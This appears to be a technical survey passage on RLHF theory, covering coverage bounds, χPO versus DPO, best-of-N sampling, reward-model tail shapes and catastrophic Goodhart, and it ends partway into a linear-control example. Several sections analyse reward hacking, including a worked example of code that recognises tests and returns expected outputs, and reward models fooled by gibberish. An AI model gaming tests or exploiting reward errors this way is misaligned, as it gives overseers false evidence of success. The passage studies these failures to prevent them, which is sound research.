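A model class can contain the right reward function and training can still miss it, because the data include too few of the responses that matter. A reward model is reliable only for answers like those people compared, and preference training changes which answers the model writes. Coverage assumptions limit how rare the new answers may be among the old ones. They use the coefficient C from the bound of Huang and colleagues, which for a target policy π is

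C = E[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], with responses y drawn from π.

The reference policy itself has C = 1. A policy that concentrates on responses the reference policy seldom gives has a large C.

### From error on the data to error under a new policy

Let e be the size of the reward model's error on a response, and let ε be the root-mean-square of e over responses from the reference policy. Training on comparisons makes ε small. To get the average error under π, weight each reference response by the ratio w = π/π_ref:

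E_π[e] = E_ref[w · e] ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[e²] = √C · ε

The middle step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, under which the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares. The last step holds because the average of w² over the reference policy equals the average of w over π, which is C. Huang and colleagues apply this argument to the difference in reward between two responses, which is the only information that comparisons provide.

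If ε is 0.1 and C is 4, the average error under the new policy is at most 0.2. If C is 10,000, the limit is 10, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The error can also equal the limit. Suppose the reward model is wrong about only one response, whose reward is off by 1, and the reference policy gives that response 1% of the time. Then ε is 0.1. A policy that always gives this response has C = 100 and an average error of 1, which is √100 × 0.1. Optimisation tends to find such policies because it favours responses with high predicted rewards, including overrated ones.

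Some guarantees require coverage of every policy in the class, so their bounds depend on the largest C of any policy. A class of language models includes policies that always give some absurd response, so this maximum is extremely large. A single-policy guarantee depends only on the C of the policy one wants to match. It usually holds for all comparison policies at once, including the reference policy, which has C = 1, so it also implies that training does not make the model much worse.

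### Counting responses, answers or features

A good policy can have a large C, because small differences in each token's probability multiply over a long response. Suppose each token of a 500-token response is 1.05 times as likely under the target policy as under the reference policy. The whole response is then 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁰, times as likely. If this holds for every response the target policy gives, √C is about 200,000, and ε would have to be below 0.0000005 to keep the error under 0.1.

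This can happen even when the target policy differs only slightly from the reference policy at each step. For example, the target policy could copy the reference policy but exclude, at each step, a set of tokens with a combined probability of 4.8%, which makes each remaining token 1.05 times as likely. The reference policy would write 500 tokens without using an excluded one about once in 40 billion attempts.

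Coverage is much better if only the final answer matters. Suppose the reference model solves a mathematics problem in 5% of attempts, and the target is the reference policy restricted to its correct solutions. Each correct solution becomes 20 times as likely, so C is 20 whether the solutions have 50 tokens or 5,000. Another policy that is always correct but always uses one particular wording may have a C in the billions. A single-policy guarantee applies to either target, so the developer can rely on the one with a C of 20. Answer-level coverage is the total probability of all acceptable responses, while sequence-level coverage compares the probabilities of individual texts. Answer-level coverage is enough only when the reward ignores how the model reached the answer. If a proof must be valid line by line, or code must contain no hidden flaw, fewer responses are acceptable and C rises.

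One can also measure coverage in terms of features. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. If the features were length and politeness, for example, data that varied in both would determine the two weights, and so the reward of unseen responses. They prove that enough prompts identify the true weights exactly if the responses vary in every feature direction. They consider this condition unrealistic because the features of real text tend to lie in a small part of the feature space.

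Li and colleagues' weaker condition, feature coverage, requires that the part of any feature vector outside the directions seen so far shrink as the dataset grows. With n prompts, the policy that is best on the training data then has a suboptimality gap of order n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. For stochastic gradient ascent with T steps, the order is T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2). Halving the first term takes 256 times as many steps, and halving the second takes four times as many prompts. The analysis assumes that the true rewards are available during training, so it covers generalisation from some prompts to others but not a reward model that is wrong about unfamiliar responses. It also assumes fixed features, whereas a network's features change as it trains.

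### Why a KL penalty gives no single-policy guarantee

Suppose training picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimated reward. Its shortfall against a comparison policy π⋆ is at most the reward error under π⋆ plus the reward error under π̂:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C⋆ + ε√Ĉ

C⋆ may be small. But Ĉ belongs to a policy that training selects partly for the reward model's mistakes, and only the largest coefficient in the class limits it. Now subtract a penalty of β times C from each policy's estimated reward before choosing. The bound becomes

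J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C⋆ + βC⋆ + (ε√Ĉ − βĈ).

The bracketed term is at most ε²/(4β) for any Ĉ, so the bound does not depend on this unknown coefficient. With β = ε/(2√C⋆), the whole bound is 2ε√C⋆, or 0.4 in the example with ε = 0.1 and C = 4. Theorists call this approach pessimism because it penalizes a policy where the data give little evidence about its rewards.

Huang and colleagues call their variant of DPO chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, because in their convention C equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. χPO adds the ratio z = π/π_ref, which is the derivative of the chi-squared penalty, to DPO's log z. It keeps the logarithm because the logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which is necessary for getting the implicit reward from the policy. Huang and colleagues prove that the trained policy maximises the penalised objective under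 its own implicit reward, and the cancellation then works much as above.

A KL penalty can't cancel the error in this way because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. Consider a policy that gives a one-in-a-trillion response 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its KL divergence is only 2.4, but its C is ten billion. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to e²⁰, or 485 million, times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Adding the chi-squared term lowers this limit to 1 + 1/β, or 21.

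Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses to one prompt. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, the reference policy gives an ordinary response (reward 0.5) half the time and a poor one (reward 0) almost all the rest of the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 1 in 20,000 each. The learner knows that one of them has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which. About 14% of datasets contain neither rare response, and the learner may then assign the reward of 1 to the wrong one. The table gives the resulting policies.

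| Training | Ordinary response | Overrated rare response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.005% | 0.25 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 31% | 69% | 0.16 |
| DPO, β = 0.11 | 98% | 0.9% | 0.49 |
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.50 |

With β = 0.05, DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data and moves most of that probability to a response that isn't in it. Practitioners had already noticed that DPO often makes both preferred and rejected answers less likely. A larger β fixes the problem in this example, but Huang and colleagues prove that no β works in a more elaborate case. Adding an imitation loss to DPO, as *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* proposes, does not help in that case either.

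The team also trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. They used GPT-4o to judge how often the summaries beat a baseline, and the table shows the average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
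| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and there the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. χPO degrades less than DPO when β is poorly chosen or training runs too long, as the theory predicts. It still degrades, as the drop to 48% shows, and the experiment covers only one small model on one task.

Single-policy guarantees are impossible when preferences may be cyclic and no true reward exists. Huang and colleagues construct two problems that differ only in what people prefer. In both, the data cover an unbeatable policy well, since no response is more than twice as likely under that policy as in the data. Yet for any algorithm, some rival policy beats the one it learns by a fixed margin in at least one of the problems, however many comparisons the algorithm has. Showing that a policy is unbeatable also requires data about its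 rivals.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling leaves the model as it is. It draws N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Each response becomes at most N times as likely as before, so C is at most N and the reward error is at most ε√N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that, up to constants, the shortfall against a policy with coefficient C is at most

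R · C · log(R/ε)/N + ε√N,

where R is the top of the reward scale. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response as good as the comparison policy's. The second term grows.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain worthless response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives it the top score. If all its other scores are right, ε is only 0.01. Best-of-N returns the worthless response 1% of the time at N = 100, 63% of the time at N = 10,000, and almost always at N = 100,000. Drawing more samples makes the result worse, and it worsens faster if the reward error is heavy-tailed. Huang and colleagues prove that for every N there are problems on which best-of-N loses about ε√N.

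The best compromise is an N of about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a shortfall of about (Cε²)^(1/3). With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, N is about 140 and the shortfall is about 0.12. The 2025 paper also gives a sampling method based on the chi-squared penalty, with a shortfall on the order of ε√C, or 0.04 here. No method can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of ε√C. The chi-squared method accepts a response with a probability that rises linearly with its score above a threshold, and drawing more samples does not weaken its guarantee.

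Best-of-N does better when no response is much more likely under the good policy than under the reference. This is the case when the reward only marks answers as right or wrong, since restricting the reference policy to correct answers raises the probability of each by the same factor. Experiments with Phi-3-Mini, a small model, are consistent with this. On school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 8,192 answers with a weak reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%, a difference within the error bars.

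Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average reward is often the wrong measure of a policy. Developers usually learn only which of two responses people prefer, so Sriraman and Block use the policy's win rate against the reference policy instead. They measure the reward model's error by ε_pw, which is essentially how often the model ranks two responses from the reference policy wrongly. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

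A large N is still harmful, because the error term is now roughly N · ε_pw. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M by score. With M = 100, the worthless response in the example appears at most about 1% of the time, however large N is. They also prove that when the goal is win rate, the chi-squared method can be worse than this one by an arbitrarily large factor.

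The two papers don't contradict each other, because they assume different things about the reward model and aim at different targets. The choice of target matters a great deal for safety, because a win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one equally, as one loss each. A policy can therefore have a nearly optimal win rate and still do serious harm in the few cases it loses. Average reward can reflect the difference if the reward scale separates clumsy answers from dangerous ones.

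### What experiments with language models show

The coefficient C is an average of ratios, so a few responses with very large ratios can dominate it. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace C with a coverage profile, the probability that a response from the target policy is at least N times as likely under that policy as under the trained model. They prove that best-of-N with about N samples, given a perfect judge of success, falls short of the target by roughly this probability.

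Cross-entropy, the usual measure of pre-training, predicts coverage poorly. Chen and colleagues show that the profile at N is at most KL/log(N/e), where KL is the divergence of the model from the data over the whole text. For a 500-token text with a divergence of 0.05 per token, KL is 25, and lowering the bound to 10% would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ samples. But the bound is often far too pessimistic. Suppose one in 5,000 responses in the data is a particular response that is absent from a training set of 1,000. A model that gives it probability zero has an infinite KL divergence, yet leaves only 0.02% of responses uncovered. The paper proves that, given realizability, next-word training achieves good coverage with little or no dependence on text length in several settings where KL grows with length.

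Nobody can measure the profile for an ordinary language model, because that requires knowing the true probability of each text in the data distribution. Chen and colleagues therefore used a graph-reasoning task whose distribution they knew. The trained models' KL divergence grew in proportion to text length, but their coverage did not get worse with length. During training, coverage sometimes got worse while KL kept improving, and for large N coverage predicted success better than KL did.

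Practitioners usually estimate answer-level coverage instead, by sampling many responses and counting the correct ones. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can overstate what a model can do because lucky guesses count. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,000 uniformly random guesses will include the correct answer at least once 63% of the time.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied coverage directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The target behaviour was a 14-word film quotation. They fine-tuned some copies of each model to produce it more often, and trained others against it until its probability was near zero. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the complete quotation. The table gives the quotation's frequency in 10,000 samples before and after reinforcement learning.

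| Model | Raised beforehand | Unmodified | Suppressed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

If the model never produces the quotation, all samples earn the same reward and the gradient vanishes. However, there is no universal threshold for the starting success rate. Starting at 3.5% was enough for the quotation, but on one problem from the AIME mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved only from 3.9% to 10.2%.

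Partial credit changed that result. When a second language model rewarded each of five intermediate steps, success on the AIME problem rose from 3.9% to 92.2%. With a reward for near misses, Qwen3-1.7B reached almost 50% on the quotation. Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. However, their partial rewards were tailored to a single known solution, which few real tasks have.

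In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asked whether having the component skills is enough for a model. The task applies two operations to five-digit strings: F rotates the string by one place, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping around after 9. Each problem chains two to four operations and uses both F and G. Qu trained three small models on different mixtures of examples, tested each with 64 attempts at 150 new problems, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all three, rewarding an attempt only if every step was correct. The table shows the success rate of a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

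| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 chained examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 chained examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 chained examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Three models that had learned both operations performed each one almost perfectly but solved none of the chained problems in 9,600 attempts. Two of them then learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Qu found in the training logs that the third, Gemma, did learn because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning began. Those successes, possibly as few as 6 in 128,000 samples, were enough for it to learn from.

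Training also widened the range of problems the model could solve. With 300 chained examples, the share of new problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B could solve at least once in 64 attempts rose from 53% to 97%. So the base model needs to succeed on some training problems, and what it learns from them can carry over to problems it had never solved. The theorems above don't capture this, since they treat the model as a list of probabilities and ignore how learning one response changes the probability of others.

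### Coverage of harmful behaviour

The definition of C does not distinguish good behaviour from bad. A model can cover useful answers well and give harmful ones negligible probability, but a broadly trained model is likely to cover a good deal of both. Many harmful acts also combine skills that are useful separately. In Qu's experiment, 100 chained examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from zero to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. If harmful combinations can be learned in the same way, their absence from a base model gives little protection against their appearing after further training.

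Low coverage of harm gives a guarantee in some cases. If the reference model behaves harmfully in one response in a million, best-of-N with N = 1,000 does so in at most one in 1,000, even if the reward model favours the harm. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, the exact optimum under χPO's penalty does so in at most 21 in a million. The corresponding bound for a KL penalty is 485 million times the original rate, which is above 100% and so guarantees nothing. These bounds apply to the total probability of harmful responses, so they don't depend on the length of the texts. Using them requires a reliable estimate of the reference model's very small rate of harm on the prompts that users will actually send.

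Clay and colleagues' suppressed models are the closest experimental evidence, although the behaviours were a film quotation and a mathematics answer. Success stayed at 0% in every suppressed run. But the mathematics result comes from 128 samples, too few to rule out a rate of 2%, and with partial credit the suppressed model regained many of the intermediate steps. Gemma's result is another reason for caution, because reinforcement learning made a behaviour common that had not appeared in any of 9,600 test samples.

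Keeping harmful text out of the data can also make the reward model less accurate. If the comparison data contain no harmful responses, they provide no direct evidence that people reject such responses, and the reward model's error may be largest on them. A developer who wants an accurate reward model therefore needs harmful examples in the comparisons, but also needs a base model that rarely produces harm if reinforcement learning is to avoid it. Both are possible if the comparisons include responses from other sources. However, the bound for χPO assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy, so the developer would need a version of the theorem that measures coverage against the mixed data.

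## Reward error: when a KL penalty limits reward hacking

Coverage bounds summarise a reward model's error in one number, its typical size on the reference policy's responses, and allow for the worst arrangement of that error. Another line of theory looks at how the error is distributed. It writes the learned reward of a response as

U = V + X,

where V is the true utility and X is the reward model's error. Training can raise U by finding responses with a high V or responses with a high X. Reward hacking is the second of these, and developers use the KL penalty to limit it.

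Whether the penalty works depends partly on how fast the tail of U, P(U > t) under the reference policy, falls as t grows. A tail is light if it falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and heavy if it falls more slowly than every such exponential. The normal distribution has a light tail, while a Pareto distribution with P(U > t) = t^(−3) for t above 1 has a heavy one. The probability of a value above 10 is about 10⁻²³ under a standard normal distribution and 1 in 1,000 under this Pareto distribution.

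### High reward at almost no KL cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct such a policy, one can choose a number c and a larger threshold t, raise the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t while keeping their relative proportions, and scale down the probabilities of all other responses to compensate. The rare responses above t then contribute more than (c/t) · t = c to the average reward.

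If q is the original probability of a reward above t, and p = c/t is the new one, the KL divergence is

p · log(p/q) + (1−p) · log((1−p)/(1−q)).

The second term goes to zero as t grows. For the Pareto tail, q = t^(−3), so the first term is (c/t) · log(ct²), which also goes to zero because the logarithm grows much more slowly than t. For an exponential tail, log(1/q) = t and the KL divergence approaches c. For a normal tail, log(1/q) is about t²/2 and the KL divergence grows without limit. The table gives the KL divergence for c = 10 in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

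| Threshold t | New frequency of rewards above t | KL, Pareto tail | KL, exponential tail | KL, normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5 million |

In the Pareto case, the average reward is above 16 in every row, compared with 1.5 for the reference policy. With such a reward, the RLHF objective has no maximum for any penalty weight β.

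A small KL divergence does limit how much the average of a light-tailed quantity can change. If V is normal with standard deviation 1, a divergence of d nats can raise its average by at most √(2d), which is 0.024 in the last row. So the average of U can go to infinity while the average of V stays almost where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

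The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence will both keep growing. Training can also reinforce only the responses it samples, and in the Pareto example the reference policy gets a reward above 10,000 only once in 10¹² responses. A reader commenting on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the paper, argued that rewards extreme enough to change the policy would be easy to spot as outliers during training. The post originally described such a policy as impossible to recognise from its actions, but the authors changed this to "difficult".

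### Light tails with independent error

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average true utility of the best policy grows without bound as β goes to zero if V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and X is independent of V under the reference policy. Independence here means that the quality of a response doesn't help predict the error in its score.

This follows from the closed form of the best policy, which contains the factor e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), where U is the reward, V the true utility and X the error. If X is independent of V, the second factor favours good and bad responses equally, so V shifts as much as it would if training used the true utility. For example, let V be normal with standard deviation 1 and X normal with standard deviation 3. At β = 1, the average reward rises by 10 and the average utility by 1, so nine tenths of the apparent gain is error. Halving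 β still doubles the real gain, from 1 to 2.

Kwa and colleagues state the theorem for all light tails, but a best policy exists for every β only if the tails fall faster than every exponential, as those of a normal distribution do. With a tail of e^(−t), the objective has no maximum when β is 1 or less.

Exponential tails are also a borderline case for best-of-N sampling. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) considers true utility that has an upper limit and error that is independent of it. At extremely high scores, expected true utility approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, returns to the reference average if they are heavy-tailed, and levels off in between if their tails are exponential. For example, if half of all responses are correct (V = 1 rather than 0) and the error tail falls like e^(−t), even the highest-scoring responses are correct only 73% of the time.

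### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy than random text.

They examined the scores with probability plots and the Hill estimator. A normal probability plot sorts the scores and plots each against the value that a normal distribution would have at the same rank. Normal data form a straight line, and a heavier upper tail bends the line upwards. An exponential probability plot uses an exponential distribution instead, and a light tail keeps the line straight or bends it downwards.

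The Hill estimator takes the k largest scores and averages log(score/threshold), where the threshold is the next-largest score. For a Pareto tail t^(−a), the average approaches 1/a, so a plot against k should level off at a positive value. But every term is positive, so the estimator returns a positive number for any tail. *SHIFT* (2026) notes that this happens even for bounded data, where the number no longer describes which averages are finite. For standard normal data, the estimate is about 0.13 from the top 1% of values and 0.08 from the top 0.1%. The estimate also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which responses are preferred, but it lowers the 0.13 estimate to about 0.03.

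The Pythia scores on random text and the Starling scores on chat responses looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous because the exponential plot had an outlier and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range. Taken at face value, that estimate would correspond to a Pareto tail with a = 5, but Kwa and colleagues considered it consistent with a light tail.

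Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24. Now consider a policy that gives this sequence a fraction α of the time and otherwise behaves like the chat model. If the chat model gives the sequence with probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

α(log α − log q).

With α = 0.01 and log q = −1339.70, this is 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats. (The paper's printed formula has the wrong sign in front of 1339.70.) The average reward rises by only about 0.026. This figure implies that the chat model's average is −0.33, but the printed subtraction uses +0.33, which would give a rise of 0.019. Either way, the gain is very small for that much KL divergence, since 13.35 nats would be enough to restrict the chat model to the best 1 in 630,000 of its responses.

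That comparison also shows how little of the tail a sample of 16,000 covers. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric tail model or check whether the result was stable across thresholds. In Zhou's own tests of toxicity scores, adding noise to a model appeared to change its tail index by 0.28 in a pilot with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. The scores, which lie between 0 and 1, gave tail indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails. With the bounds removed by a transformation and a higher threshold, the indices were between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails.

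Evidence on newer reward models is mixed. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a small model to exploit Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B under a KL penalty, the Skywork scores developed a heavier upper tail. As the policy moved away from the reference, the Skywork score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties, a family that includes a close relative of the chi-squared penalty, both scores rose and levelled off. A Rényi penalty of the order they used is never smaller than the KL penalty at the same β, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. The second reward model is also only a proxy for true utility.

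*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that another Skywork model gave nonsensical text an average score of 16.86, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5's answers. Tail plots of ordinary responses would not show this weakness, because an ordinary language model almost never writes such text.

### Why light tails are not enough

All these tests measure the reward U, while the positive theorem requires a light-tailed error X. Usually both are light-tailed if U is, but Kwa and colleagues note that U can be light-tailed when V and X are both heavy-tailed, if their extremes cancel. The independence assumption is a more serious problem. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that optimising small reward models too far reduces true quality. Light-tailed, independent error would prevent this decline, so either the tails in those experiments were heavier than in these tests or the error was not independent.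 Kwa and colleagues favour the second explanation. A reply to the forum version calls the independence assumption "required and pretty unrealistic".

Even a well-calibrated reward model violates the assumption that its error is independent of the true utility V. Calibration means that responses with a score of 5, for example, have an average utility of 5. But the score doesn't capture everything that makes a response good, so it tends to be too low for the best responses and too high for the worst. The error is therefore negatively correlated with V.

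The guarantee can fail if the error depends even slightly on whether a response is useful, even when all errors are normal with mean zero. Suppose half the reference policy's responses are useful (V = 1) and half are useless (V = 0). In one case, the error has standard deviation 1 for all responses. In the other, the standard deviation is 1 for useful responses and 1.2 for useless ones. The table shows the best policy under the KL penalty in each case.

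| β | Useful responses, equal error spread | Useful responses, wider spread for useless ones | Average learned reward in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 69% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 75% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 38% | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.0006% | 14.4 |

If the reward error within a group of responses has standard deviation σ, the penalty formula multiplies the group's total probability by e^(V/β + σ²/(2β²)). When β is small, the σ² term dominates, and the policy moves to the group with the most variable errors. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward sees no warning.

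Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling. If the errors are normal and their spread depends on utility, selection converges on the utility level with the largest spread, which may be worse than a random choice. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that if correct answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises at first as the number of samples grows, then eventually falls towards zero. With the wider spread in the table, the share of useful responses peaks at about 78% with around 100 samples and then declines slowly, so a test with a few dozen samples would show only improvement.

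It is hard to weaken the independence condition. One might hope that it is enough for the error to be light-tailed and to average zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal, and the error has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Selecting ever higher rewards then brings the average utility to 1 and no further, instead of to infinity. (Their footnote gives the limit as 0, but within that range a higher V still makes a high score more likely.)

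Tasks with checkable answers allow a direct test, because V is known. Gui and colleagues examined 13 learned reward models on five such tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in Python programming, the top eighth of responses by score were correct less often than average. For one of these models, a Starling-7B reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with a random choice, even though its model family had looked light-tailed on chat text.

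Gui and colleagues also compared ways to predict where limiting the number of samples would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the spread of the top scores got 0.36, the share of correct answers among the top scores got 0.98, and the model's ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs got 0.97. These results cover selection among samples, not training with a KL penalty, but they suggest measuring which high-scoring responses are good rather than the shape of the reward distribution.

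### Bounded and automatically checked rewards

Developers can satisfy the tail condition by clipping a learned reward to a fixed range, or by replacing it with a program that runs tests and returns a score between 0 and 1. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of d nats raises the average reward by at most √(d/2), so the Pareto construction no longer works. But as Kwa and colleagues point out, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward would have no reason to avoid enormous losses if the reward treated them the same as moderate ones.

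Bounded rewards also leave room for ordinary reward hacking. As *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out, maximising a reward can lead to hacking as soon as one bad output scores above the best one. Suppose a reference policy solves a programming task honestly in 0.1% of attempts, and in 1% it writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. One of the 20 tests is itself wrong, so honest solutions score 0.95 and the test-gaming code scores 1. All other attempts score 0. The best policies under a KL penalty are these:

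| β | Honest solutions | Test-gaming code |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 0.07% | 99.9% |

A moderate KL penalty makes honest solutions 57 times as common, but most of the output is still fraudulent. With a weak penalty, honest solutions become less common than they were before training.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a catalogue of dozens of real cases of agents hacking programmed rewards in robotics, simulation and reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues mention an agent that learned to score highly in a racing game without completing the course. Such cases don't contradict the positive theorem, because the errors of programmed rewards usually depend on what the agent does. In the programming example, the error is 1 for test-gaming code, −0.05 for honest solutions and 0 for everything else.

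Bounding the reward makes it harder for the error to be independent of utility. If the reward and the utility both lie between 0 and 1, the reward cannot overrate a perfect response or underrate a worthless one. When both kinds of response occur, the error can be independent of utility only if it is always zero. A developer who clips rewards to meet the tail condition therefore gives up independence, unless the reward is already error-free.

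The theorem explains how a noisy reward can still be useful, but it gives little assurance about a particular system. Checking independence requires knowing the true utility of many responses, including the rare ones that training will favour. If developers could measure that utility reliably, they could train on it directly. The chi-squared guarantees depend on a small average error and good coverage rather than on independence.

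## Gradient domination: when training reaches the best policy

The guarantees so far assume that training finds the best policy under its objective. In practice, training takes many small steps along a gradient and stops when progress slows or the budget runs out. If the objective has flat regions far from the optimum, a run can stop in one, and the guarantees don't apply to the policy it returns.

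The gradient domination assumption excludes such places by requiring the gradient to be large wherever the objective is far from its best value.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

Let f be the loss to minimise, which for a policy is minus its average reward, and let f* be its lowest value. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality holds with a constant μ > 0 if, at every parameter setting x,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ · (f(x) − f*).

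Polyak and Łojasiewicz published the condition independently in 1963. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt named it after both men in a 2016 article, which they look back on in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026).

The convergence proof takes two steps. Suppose f is also smooth with constant L. A gradient step of size 1/L then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), and by the PL inequality ‖∇f(x)‖² is at least 2μ(f(x) − f*). Together these give

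f(x_{t+1}) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L) · (f(x_t) − f*).

Each step removes at least a fraction μ/L of the remaining gap. If L/μ is 100, about 690 steps are enough to shrink the gap by a factor of 1,000. If L/μ is 10¹², the proof guarantees that reduction only after about 7 trillion steps.

Where the gradient is zero, the inequality implies f(x) = f*, so every stationary point is a global optimum, even if f is not convex. For example, the function x² + 3sin²(x) bends downwards in places, and its slope falls to about 1.5 near x = 2.2, but the slope is zero only at the minimum. Karimi and colleagues plot a two-dimensional "toilet flush" function on which the gradient step sometimes points away from the solution, yet gradient descent still converges at a geometric rate.

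The retrospective also lists criticisms of the condition. It is hard to verify, and the sum of two PL functions need not be PL. RLHF's objective is an average over prompts, so a PL inequality for each prompt would not guarantee one for the whole objective. The constant μ can also be so small that the guaranteed rate is useless for any realistic number of steps. The condition cannot hold globally for standard neural networks, because their losses have stationary points that are not optimal.

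### Linear control

The best-known positive results concern the linear-quadratic regulator, a control problem in which the state changes linearly and the cost is quadratic in the state and the control effort. In *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*, Sontag (2025) gives a one-dimensional example. The state x starts at 1 and changes at a rate u, and the policy u = −kx pushes it back to zero with strength k > 0. The total cost is

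f(k) = (1 + k²)/(2k),

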